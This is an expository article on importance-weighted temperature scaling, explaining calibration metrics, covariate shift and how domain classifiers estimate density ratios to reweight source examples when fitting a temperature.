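# Importance-weighted temperature scaling with density ratios from domain classifiers

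## Calibration, temperature scaling and a change of domain

Temperature scaling is a way to correct a classifier's confidence after training. It divides the model's raw scores by one positive number, the temperature, which the user chooses using labelled examples. Importance-weighted temperature scaling is a variant for the common case where the labelled examples come from one kind of input, but the model will be used on another kind that has no labels.

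Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its own answer being correct. Calibration is the agreement between that probability and how often such answers turn out to be correct. Take a weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster is overconfident, and if it rains on 90, underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal version, with $\hat Y$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat P$ for the confidence:

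$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability on the left is taken over a population of cases, so whether a model is calibrated depends on the population as well as the model. For example, a weather forecaster whose probabilities are well calibrated in Lisbon may be poorly calibrated in Bergen.

Calibration is also different from the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence with its results on 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The probabilities were numerically off but still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714 (the chance that a random success has a higher score than a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing). Temperature scaling is a tool for such errors, where the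 order is informative but the numbers are wrong.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

At each step a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. Multiple-choice questions make confidence easy to measure, because the options can be labelled with letters and softmax applied to only those letters' logits at the position where the answer belongs. The language model then behaves like any classifier with a fixed set of classes. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, build a family of small models around this method.

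A free-form answer has no such fixed set. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives long answers low scores just because they are long, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They also found that this score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, identical answers had a mean score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced them. The prompt and the scoring rule therefore have to stay fixed when a temperature is moved between domains, or the effect of a changed procedure will be mistaken for the effect of a changed domain.

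The model can also state its confidence as a number, which requires no access to logits. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for an answer letter and a probability from 0 to 100. Stated numbers are coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on one task the models without a reasoning mode gave a multiple of 5% about nine times in ten. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) lists another option: asking the same question repeatedly and using the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence.

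### Log loss, Brier score and expected calibration error

Log loss looks at the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$, and averages over $n$ examples:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The loss on an example is 0.105 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

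The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome. Write $\hat p_i$ for the confidence in the chosen answer, and let $r_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - r_i)^2.$$

Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse than this on their 200 questions.

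Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model assigns it probability $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, with $n_b$ the number of answers in bin $b$:

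$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

ECE is the easiest of the three to interpret, since an ECE of 5% means that confidence is off by about five points on average. But it depends on the choice of bins, and it can be zero even when confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as with a model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

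### Temperature scaling

Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the logits for $K$ possible answers. Temperature scaling replaces the model's probabilities by

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad T > 0.$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a higher temperature makes them more equal and a lower one makes them less equal. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the top answer has probability 0.84 at $T = 1$, 0.63 at $T = 2$ and 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. The "temperature" setting that chatbot users raise to get more varied text uses the same formula, but they choose its value by taste, without using labels.

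The user computes the logits once on labelled validation examples that played no part in training, then picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this optimisation is easy because the loss is convex in $1/T$, with a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one validation example wrong. If the model gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. This is a real risk with a small validation set.

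They also show that, at the minimum, the average log loss on the validation examples equals the average entropy of the rescaled predictions, which is the expected log loss if those predictions were the correct probabilities. The fitted temperature therefore matches the model's expected loss to its actual loss *on these examples*. Examples with similar logits but more errors would require a higher temperature.

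Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$, which preserves the ranking of the answers to each question and so leaves accuracy unchanged. For a single score, such as a stated probability $s$, one divides the log-odds $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ by $T$. This also preserves the order across questions, so AUROC does not change, as Afrin and Shihab prove. With more than two options, the order across questions can change. Suppose one question has a single serious rival, 1 logit behind the top answer, and another has three rivals that each trail by 2.2 logits. The confidences in the two top answers are 0.73 and 0.75 at $T = 1$, but 0.62 and 0.50 at $T = 2$.

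Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test calibration. It became popular after Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but also badly overconfident, and that a single temperature corrected most of the overconfidence. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. The gains on text were more mixed. ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and from 8.0% to 4.1% for sorting news articles by topic.

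Platt scaling, an older, related method, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, instead of one. It turns a score $s$ into $\sigma(as+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability.

### A temperature that no longer fits

Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test examples all come from the same distribution. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, drop that assumption. In their setting, the labelled validation examples come from a source domain, but the model will be used in a target domain where only unlabelled inputs are available. For example, a firm might have thousands of graded answers to general-knowledge questions and now want to use its model on customers' legal questions. It receives hundreds of these questions every day, but needs a lawyer to grade the answers.

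How far can the temperature be off? Yan and Guo provide a clean measurement, because they compare the same logits before and after scaling. They fitted one temperature, 1.108, for their smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) on about 2,000 held-out decisions and then computed ECE separately for each of the four domains in their benchmark:

| Domain | ECE at T = 1 | ECE at T = 1.108 |
|---|---|---|
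| All together | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Financial | 1.50% | 3.06% |

The model had been overconfident by three points on general questions and almost perfectly calibrated on medical ones. A single temperature lowered its confidence on both, which improved calibration on general questions but made the model underconfident on medical ones. When the domains were pooled, errors of opposite sign cancelled within the shared bins, so the pooled calibration error looked excellent even though the error in every individual domain was higher. Calibration worsened by a point or two, in domains that the model had all seen in training. This does not always happen, since one temperature improved all four domains for the 2-billion-parameter model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that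 a temperature from one domain does not generalise to others. That seems too strong as a universal rule but fair as a warning.

Larger gaps appear when the difficulty changes. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found them overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, but underconfident, with one exception, on school science questions and on reading comprehension. A temperature above 1 that suits the logic problems would worsen the underconfidence on the science questions. To vary the difficulty without changing the topic, they asked the models to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. The models were overconfident for a margin of one year, with an average confidence of 34% against a true chance of 10%, and underconfident for a margin of 20 years,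 with an average confidence of 81% against a true chance of 92%.

So a correction can still work after a change of topic, provided the gap between confidence and accuracy stays similar. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports the same pattern for corrections carried between three datasets. When source and target had similar gaps, a correction from the source dataset did nearly as well as one fitted on the target, and it tended to do worse as the gaps diverged. Unfortunately, computing the target's gap requires target labels.

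### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Unlabelled target inputs alone are not enough to calibrate a model on the target domain. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example in which the target has a single input, and the model's answer is correct with probability 1/4 in one possible world and 3/4 in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any procedure must output the same confidence in both, and that confidence will be off by at least 1/4 in at least one of them. Every label-free method therefore has to assume something about how the target differs from the source. Statisticians distinguish three cases of such differences.

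Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of kitchen appliances might be applied to reviews of garden tools. The vocabulary is new, but readers would judge any given review the same way in either domain.

Under **label shift** the labels change in frequency while the inputs that go with each label look as they did before: spam rises from a fifth of all e-mail to a half, but the typical spam message has not changed. (A doubtful message is now more likely to be spam, so this is not covariate shift.)

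Under **conditional shift**, the same input has a different label or different label probabilities in the new domain. For example, "completely unpredictable" is praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a car's steering.

A real change of domain may contain some of each. Importance-weighted temperature scaling assumes covariate shift, and even this milder case can make a calibrator fitted on source data inaccurate on target data. Pampari and Ermon calibrated a classifier on source data in a synthetic example with two classes and the same labelling rule in both domains. Of the source points with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% were positive, as expected, but nearly all the target points in that range were positive.

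### The method in outline

Pampari and Ermon propose keeping the labelled source examples but weighting them unequally. They train a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires only knowing where each input came from. They use its output to estimate the density ratio for each source example, which is how much more common such an input is in the target than in the source. They then multiply each source example's log loss by that ratio and choose the temperature with the lowest weighted loss, leaving the model itself unchanged. If the target inputs are customers' legal questions, a general-knowledge question that reads like one of them gets a large weight, while a question about football gets almost none.

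## The weighted loss and when it changes the temperature

Importance-weighted temperature scaling minimises a weighted average loss on the source domain in place of the average loss on the target, which requires target labels to compute. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed such weights for fitting statistical models, and Pampari and Ermon applied them to calibration. The two averages are equal only under certain assumptions, and even then the weights may not change the fitted temperature.

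### From target loss to weighted source loss

Let $p_{\text{src}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{tgt}}(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in the two domains, $P_{\text{src}}(y \mid x)$ and $P_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)$ the probabilities of label $y$ for that input, and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss on an example. (For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities of inputs, and integrals replace the sums.) By definition, the average loss in the target is

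$$E_{\text{tgt}}[\ell] = \sum_x \sum_y p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\, P_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)\, \ell(x,y).$$

Under covariate shift, the source's label probabilities can stand in for the target's:

$$E_{\text{tgt}}[\ell] = \sum_x \sum_y p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\, P_{\text{src}}(y \mid x)\, \ell(x,y).$$

We now multiply and divide by $p_{\text{src}}(x)$. To avoid dividing by zero, every input that can occur in the target must have a positive probability in the source, a condition called overlap.

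$$E_{\text{tgt}}[\ell] = \sum_x \sum_y p_{\text{src}}(x)\, P_{\text{src}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)}\, \ell(x,y).$$

The fraction is the density ratio $w(x)$, and the rest is an average over the source domain:

$$E_{\text{tgt}}[\ell] = E_{\text{src}}[\,w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\,].$$

A question four times as common in the target as in the source has a ratio of 4, and one that never occurs in the target has a ratio of 0. Overlap requires only that the source cover the target's inputs, because source inputs missing from the target get no weight.

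Using the identity also requires the exact values of $w(x)$. With these, the average of $w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,y_i)$ over $n$ labelled source examples is an unbiased estimate of the target loss, though it can be far off in any one sample if a few examples have very large weights.

Afrin and Shihab prove the identity for any fixed calibration map and any loss with a finite average, so it covers both log loss and the Brier score. It does not apply directly to ECE, because ECE is not an average of losses on single examples. They require $x$ to be the complete input, including the random seed if the model's score depends on one. The input must also include anything that affects the label. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, so its label probabilities can stay the same only if the date is part of the input.

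### The weighted condition for the temperature

For temperature scaling, let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of answer $k$ to source question $i$, let $p_{ik}(T)$ be the probability of that answer after division by $T$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of the question. The weighted log loss is

$$L_w(T) = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log p_{i y_i}(T)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ rescales the loss but does not change the temperature that minimizes it. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so a density ratio estimate that is ten times too high everywhere gives the same temperature.

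Setting the derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives the condition for the minimum:

$$\sum_i w_i \Bigl( \sum_k p_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik} \;-\; z_{i y_i} \Bigr) = 0.$$

The inner sum is the expected logit of the correct answer if the rescaled probabilities were right, and $z_{iy_i}$ is its actual logit. At the best temperature, the weighted averages of the two are equal. The unweighted fit satisfies the same condition with every $w_i$ equal to 1.

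The weighted loss is still convex in $1/T$ because it is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Mattei and Loureiro's equality of average loss and average entropy at the minimum also still holds, with weighted averages on both sides. The danger of a temperature near zero remains too, and is slightly worse, because the fit pushes all confidences towards 100% if the model got every source example with a positive weight right, however many errors it made on examples with zero weight.

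### An example with easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers 100 source questions with two options each, and its chosen answer is always 2 logits ahead of the other, so its raw confidence is 0.88 on every question. The model gets 90% of the 80 easy questions right and 60% of the 20 hard ones. In the target domain, 20% of the questions are easy and 80% are hard, so an easy question has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a hard one has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4.

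| | Easy | Hard | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, right | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Weight of each question | 0.25 | 4 | |
| Weighted number of questions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Weighted number right | 18 | 48 | 66 |

When every question has the same logits, the loss is lowest at the temperature where the rescaled confidence equals the accuracy. Without weights the accuracy is 0.84, so $2/T = \log(0.84/0.16) = 1.66$ and $T$ is about 1.21. With weights the accuracy is 0.66, so $2/T = \log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$ and $T$ is about 3.02.

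At $T = 1.21$, the model's average log loss on the target is 0.738, worse than the 0.693 it would get by reporting 50% on every question. At $T = 3.02$, the loss is 0.641.

The weighted temperature doesn't help the model distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The model's confidence is 66% on both, although it gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. It is calibrated on the target as a whole, which is the most that a function of these logits can achieve. Before weighting, the model's confidence is 0.88 on every question in both domains, so monitoring it would not have revealed the shift. The weights have to be computed from the questions, which do contain information about the shift.

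Pampari and Ermon ran an experiment with the same two weights. They trained a small network to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. The ratio of the two kinds was 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target, so the exact weights were 4 and 0.25. Changing the label proportions normally produces label shift, but covariate shift also holds here because a photograph nearly determines which object is in it, so the label probabilities for a given photograph hardly change. Ordinary temperature scaling left an ECE of 12.4% on the target. The weighted version reduced it to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% from fitting the temperature on target labels.

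Results for their other three pairs of objects varied more. One pair, which went from 5:1 to 1:3, improved from 14.4% to 3.0%. Another went from 2:3 to 5:1, also a large shift, but improved only from 1.3% to 0.7% because the unweighted temperature already worked well there. The size of the shift is evidently a poor guide to how much correction is needed.

### When a premise fails

Suppose the model in the example gets only 40% of the hard target questions right, instead of 60%. Perhaps they are legal questions, and the law has changed since the experts graded the source answers. Target accuracy is now 50%, and so is the right confidence, which no finite temperature can produce. The weighted fit still gives a temperature of 3.02, because neither the source labels nor the wording of the target questions has changed.

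No use of the unlabelled questions can remove this problem. The answer is correct with probability 1/4 in one of Afrin and Shihab's two indistinguishable worlds and 3/4 in the other, so a reported confidence $q$ has errors of $|q - 1/4|$ and $|q - 3/4|$. By the triangle inequality, these add up to at least 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4. The best any procedure can do is return $q = 1/2$, which is off by 1/4 in either world.

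Even knowing the model's accuracy in the target domain would not be enough to determine its calibration error there, as another of their constructions shows. A model gives scores of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, and in the source domain each score equals the probability that the answer is correct. One target domain is identical to the source. In a second target, answers with score 1/4 are correct three quarters of the time, and those with score 3/4 are correct one quarter of the time. The score distribution is the same in all three domains and accuracy is 1/2 in each, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target and 1/2 in the second.

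Importance weighting avoids the impossibility result by making assumptions that rule out one of the worlds. If the input also occurs in the source with the same label probabilities, enough source labels will show whether the answer is correct with probability 1/4 or 3/4. Without overlap, the source labels are useless for the target, even if the covariate shift assumption holds. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, points out that two domains with no inputs in common satisfy that assumption trivially, because there is no shared input on which their label probabilities could differ.

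Partial overlap is harder to notice because the resulting temperature looks ordinary. If half of the target questions are of a kind that never occurs in the source, the weighted source average covers only the other half. The temperature then suits that half but may not suit the rest.

Inexact weights give the loss for the wrong target. Suppose the estimated weights in the example were 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.25 and 4. The weighted sample would then represent a domain with 40% hard questions, where accuracy is 0.78, and the fit would return a temperature of 1.58, which is better than the unweighted 1.21 but far from the correct 3.02. Errors that push the weights towards 1 leave the temperature between the unweighted and the correct one, but erratic errors can be more harmful. When Pampari and Ermon added increasing random noise to exact weights, the weighted calibrator eventually did worse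 than no calibration.

A poor result from weighted calibration is hard to diagnose. The label probabilities might have changed, but Afrin and Shihab list three other explanations: missing overlap, a badly estimated density ratio, and too little data (or too much regularisation). One has to test each of these before concluding that covariate shift doesn't hold.

### When weights make a difference

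Even when all the premises hold, weighting can be pointless. Shimodaira showed that weights are unnecessary for likelihood-based fits when the model is *well specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true label probabilities for every input.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for this. Suppose that a temperature $T^*$ gives the right probabilities for every input. For any one input $x$, the expected log loss at another temperature $T$ exceeds the expected log loss at $T^*$ by

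$$\sum_y p(y \mid x; T^*)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x; T^*)}{p(y \mid x; T)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. So $T^*$ is at least as good as any other temperature on each input, and therefore in every weighted average. With enough data, the fit would return the same temperature even if the weights were completely wrong, provided that the weighted examples carry some information about the temperature.

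The weights can change the best fit when the model is *misspecified*, meaning too simple to contain the true function. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on where along the curve most of the data lie. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extend this result to kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. The fit converges to the model's best approximation of the true function on whichever domain the weights describe. If the model contains the true function, that approximation is the same for every domain.

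In the well-specified case, weights can do harm as well as being unnecessary. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that, under certain regularity conditions, no method beats the plain unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, and that the weighted fit needs more data for the same accuracy. With a single parameter, their bound on the extra target loss is proportional to

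$$\frac{I_{\text{tgt}}}{I_{\text{src}}\; n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where $I$ measures how sharply the log loss in each domain curves around the right value of the parameter. The density ratio does not appear in it, so the bound still applies when some ratios are enormous. When the model is misspecified, the plain fit loses this guarantee. They show that the weighted fit is then optimal in certain worst cases, as long as the density ratio is bounded.

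Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, however many parameters the network has, so misspecification is the normal case. Ge and colleagues think the well-specified case increasingly describes practice, because large modern models can represent almost any relationship, but that reason does not apply when only the temperature is fitted.

One reason weights can change the temperature is that accuracy may not follow the curve that a single temperature produces. Suppose that some of a model's answers lead the alternative by 1 logit and the rest by 3. Those with a lead of 1 are right 73% of the time, which matches their raw confidence. Those with a lead of 3 have a raw confidence of 95% but are right only 80% of the time. The first group needs a temperature of 1 and the second a temperature of 2.16, so any single temperature is a compromise. If 80% of the source answers have a lead of 1, the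 best temperature for the source is 1.45. If 80% of the target answers have a lead of 3, the best temperature for the target is 2.07, and the source answers must be weighted to find it.

In this case, a more flexible map is an alternative to weighting. Platt scaling has two parameters and can match both accuracies exactly, with $a = 0.19$ and $b = 0.81$. Since it is well specified here, the weighted and unweighted fits agree in the limit of unlimited data.

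A more flexible map does not help when inputs with the same score differ in accuracy, as the easy and hard questions do. Any function of the score has to treat them alike. To see what happens to the accuracy at a given score $s$, let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Applying the identity to the inputs with that score gives

$$P_{\text{tgt}}(r = 1 \mid s) = \frac{E_{\text{src}}[\,w\,r \mid s\,]}{E_{\text{src}}[\,w \mid s\,]} = P_{\text{src}}(r = 1 \mid s) + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{src}}(w, r \mid s)}{E_{\text{src}}[\,w \mid s\,]}.$$

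The covariance is positive if, among source inputs with the same score, the model is more often right on those typical of the target, and negative if it is more often wrong on them. In the example, the covariance is −0.18, which accounts for the fall in accuracy from 0.84 to 0.66. If the shift changes only the distribution of scores, all inputs with the same score have the same weight, so the covariance is zero and a sufficiently flexible calibration map needs no weights.

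Tasche proves a general version of this. Covariate shift can hold on the full input but fail on a summary of it, such as a score. It holds on the summary for every overlapping target only if the summary is *sufficient*, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction of the label. Label shift on the full input, by contrast, carries over to any summary. A model's confidence is rarely a sufficient summary, so the map from confidence to accuracy may change even when the label probabilities for each full input stay the same.

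### Shifts that leave calibration unchanged

A map can nevertheless carry over without a sufficient score, if the differences between inputs happen to balance. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state exactly when this happens. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to $x$ is correct. Under covariate shift, the accuracy at confidence $s$ is the same in both domains if and only if

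$$E_{\text{src}}[\,a(x) \mid s\,] = E_{\text{tgt}}[\,a(x) \mid s\,].$$

They call this the expectation consistency condition. It means that the covariance above is zero, and it is much weaker than requiring the two domains to have the same inputs.

Their example has a single numerical input $x$, which follows a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and on +0.5 in the target. The model gives the first of two classes a probability of $1 - 0.25x^2$, while the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. (Both formulas give valid probabilities only for $x$ between −2 and 2.) Only the inputs $x$ and $-x$ share a model output, and their true probabilities are also equal. For instance, the model outputs 0.75 at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, where the true probability is 0.5. The first class therefore occurs half the time when the model outputs 0.75, in both the source and the target, even though the source has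 more inputs near −1 and the target has more near 1.

The density ratio in this example is $e^x$, so an input at 1 has more than seven times the weight of an input at −1. Yet the best temperature is the same in both domains, because the loss depends only on $|x|$, which has the same distribution in both. Weighting would therefore only add noise to the fit.

The condition guarantees only that calibration is as good in the target as in the source. The model in the example is badly calibrated in both. The condition also cannot be checked directly without target labels, because $a(x)$ is unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate $a(x)$ with an extra classifier trained on source labels and build a training loss from the estimate.

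How often real shifts are this harmless is an empirical question, and their own image experiments are not encouraging. After calibration on the source, ECE was 1.5% on source digits and 16.2% on digits from another collection. A model calibrated on artworks, cartoons and sketches had an ECE of 3.8% on those and 22.3% on photographs. In a task with a thousand kinds of object, ECE rose from 1.5% on photographs to 55.8% on sketches. These changes of domain are drastic, and overlap is also doubtful, so the results are weak evidence about milder shifts.

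### Tests in which the right weights are known

On real data, nobody knows the exact weights. Afrin and Shihab therefore constructed artificial shifts from the records of 12 language models that had graded other models' answers, each grade being a stated probability that the answer was correct. They drew 200 source answers and 2,000 target answers at a time, with 30 repetitions per model. They used Platt scaling, with a slope that could not be negative, instead of temperature scaling. The table gives the average Brier score on the target, where lower is better:

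| Artificial shift | No weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, map too simple | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The top row uses a shift designed so that weighting had to help. Answers with a score below the median were correct 75% of the time and those above it 25%, and Platt scaling with a non-negative slope cannot represent accuracy that falls as the score rises. High scores were more common in the source and low scores in the target. Weighting removed most of the avoidable error, and estimated weights did as well as exact ones.

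The improvement is less impressive in absolute terms, since reporting 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25. A likely reason is that the exact weights in this test are extreme. An answer with a score of 0 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of 1, so the fit depends on few of the 200 examples.

For the mild shift, Afrin and Shihab took the relation between score and accuracy from the real records and made low scores moderately more common in the target. The three results are practically the same. They attribute this to Platt scaling being flexible enough to handle the shift, as one would expect from the theory. A single temperature is less flexible, so weights might have mattered more for it, but they did not test this.

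One test of conditional shift kept the distribution of scores unchanged but reversed the relation between score and accuracy. The exact weights are then all 1, so weighting doesn't change the loss. In another test, with label shift, the useful weights depended on the label instead of the input. Weights based on the exact change in label frequencies reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, while weights based on an estimate of that change from unlabelled scores reduced it to 0.214.

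In both tests with covariate shift, the weights depended only on the score. The tests therefore confirm that weighting can compensate for a map that is too simple, but they do not cover the case of the easy and hard questions, where inputs with the same score differ in accuracy. Pampari and Ermon's photographs come closer, since objects of both kinds could receive the same confidence but different weights.

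## Estimating the density ratio with a domain classifier

In the example with easy and hard questions, the proportions of each kind were known. For real texts, nobody knows how probable a question is in either domain, and counting can't provide an estimate because hardly any question occurs twice. But importance weighting needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, which a domain classifier can estimate without a model of either domain.

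### From odds to density ratio

Suppose we pool $n_{\text{src}}$ source inputs with $n_{\text{tgt}}$ target inputs and train a classifier to output $c(x)$, the probability that input $x$ came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier outputs

$$c(x) = \frac{n_{\text{tgt}}\,p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{n_{\text{tgt}}\,p_{\text{tgt}}(x) + n_{\text{src}}\,p_{\text{src}}(x)}.$$

Dividing $c(x)$ by $1 - c(x)$ gives the odds of "target" against "source". The denominator cancels, which leaves

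$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} \times \frac{n_{\text{src}}}{n_{\text{tgt}}}.$$

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer derive this formula in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009), which builds on their 2007 conference paper, *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions*. They note that Prentice and Pyke used a similar formula in 1979 to estimate health risks from case-control studies.

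If 80 of 100 source questions and 20 of 100 target questions are easy, then 20 of the 100 easy questions in the pool come from the target, so $c = 0.2$ and the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For hard questions, $c = 0.8$ and the ratio is 4. With 400 source questions, still 80% easy, $c$ would fall to 0.059 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones, but multiplying $c/(1-c)$ by the source-to-target count ratio of 4 gives the same weights as before.

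The count ratio multiplies every weight by the same number, so it does not affect the fitted temperature, but it matters when checking whether the weights have a plausible size. Many programs can give the two classes equal influence during training. If that option is on, the count ratio has to be left out.

If the domain classifier is a logistic regression, the logarithm of the estimated ratio is a linear function of the features. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this form is correct when the distributions of both domains belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. For the two bell curves centred on −0.5 and +0.5, the log ratio is $x$. If the curves also differed in width, the log ratio would contain $x^2$, and the regression would need $x^2$ as a second feature.

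### The procedure step by step

1. Embed the inputs. Use one neural network to turn every source and target text into an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the text.
2. Split the source inputs so that no domain classifier will later weight an example on which it was trained.
3. Train the domain classifier on the embeddings, with "source" and "target" as the classes. Choose its settings by log loss on held-out inputs, because accuracy and AUROC do not show whether the probabilities have the right size.
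4. Calibrate the domain classifier on further held-out inputs from both domains. Ordinary temperature scaling will do, since it is always known which domain an input came from.
5. Score the held-out source validation examples and convert each $c(x)$ into a ratio with the formula above.
6. Normalise the weights by dividing them by their mean.
7. Fit the temperature $T$ by minimising the weighted log loss. This is the only step that uses the labels of the source examples.
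8. Inspect the diagnostics before using the result.

Several checks on the weights require no target labels. The average density ratio over the source domain is exactly 1, because $\sum_x p_{\text{src}}(x)\,w(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{tgt}}(x)$. If the weights average 0.3 or 5 before normalisation, something is wrong with the classifier or the counts. For any quantity computed from the input alone, such as a question's length or the model's confidence, the weighted average over the source examples should likewise be close to the plain average over the target inputs.

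Afrin and Shihab report two further diagnostics, the domain classifier's AUROC and the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples the weighted set is equivalent to. An AUROC near 1 on held-out inputs means that the domains hardly overlap in the chosen features. An AUROC near 0.5 can mean either that the domains are alike or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart.

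### Held-out weights and cross-fitting

The split in step 2 matters because a classifier partly memorises its training examples. Suppose the domain classifier estimates $c(x)$ as the share of target inputs among the five members of the pool nearest to $x$. For a new hard question, this share averages 0.8. But a hard source question that belongs to the pool is its own nearest neighbour and counts as source. Only its other four neighbours can be target inputs, so the share averages 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64. At these averages, the ratio is 1.8 instead of 4. For an easy source question in the pool, $c$ falls from 0.2 to 0.16 and the ratio from 0.25 to 0.19.

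The hard questions thus lose more than half their weight and the easy ones only a quarter, which changes the fitted temperature from 3.02 to 2.50. The error is systematic, since the source examples most typical of the target lose the most weight. In the extreme case of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, every source example in the pool gets a weight of zero.

The simplest remedy is to train the domain classifier on source inputs other than the ones being weighted. Meghrazi and Li (2026) do this in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. They fit the classifier on held-out source inputs, then weight a separate labelled sample. The held-out inputs need no labels, so a firm with 2,000 graded questions and 20,000 ungraded ones from the same source can train the classifier on the ungraded questions and keep all the graded ones for fitting the temperature.

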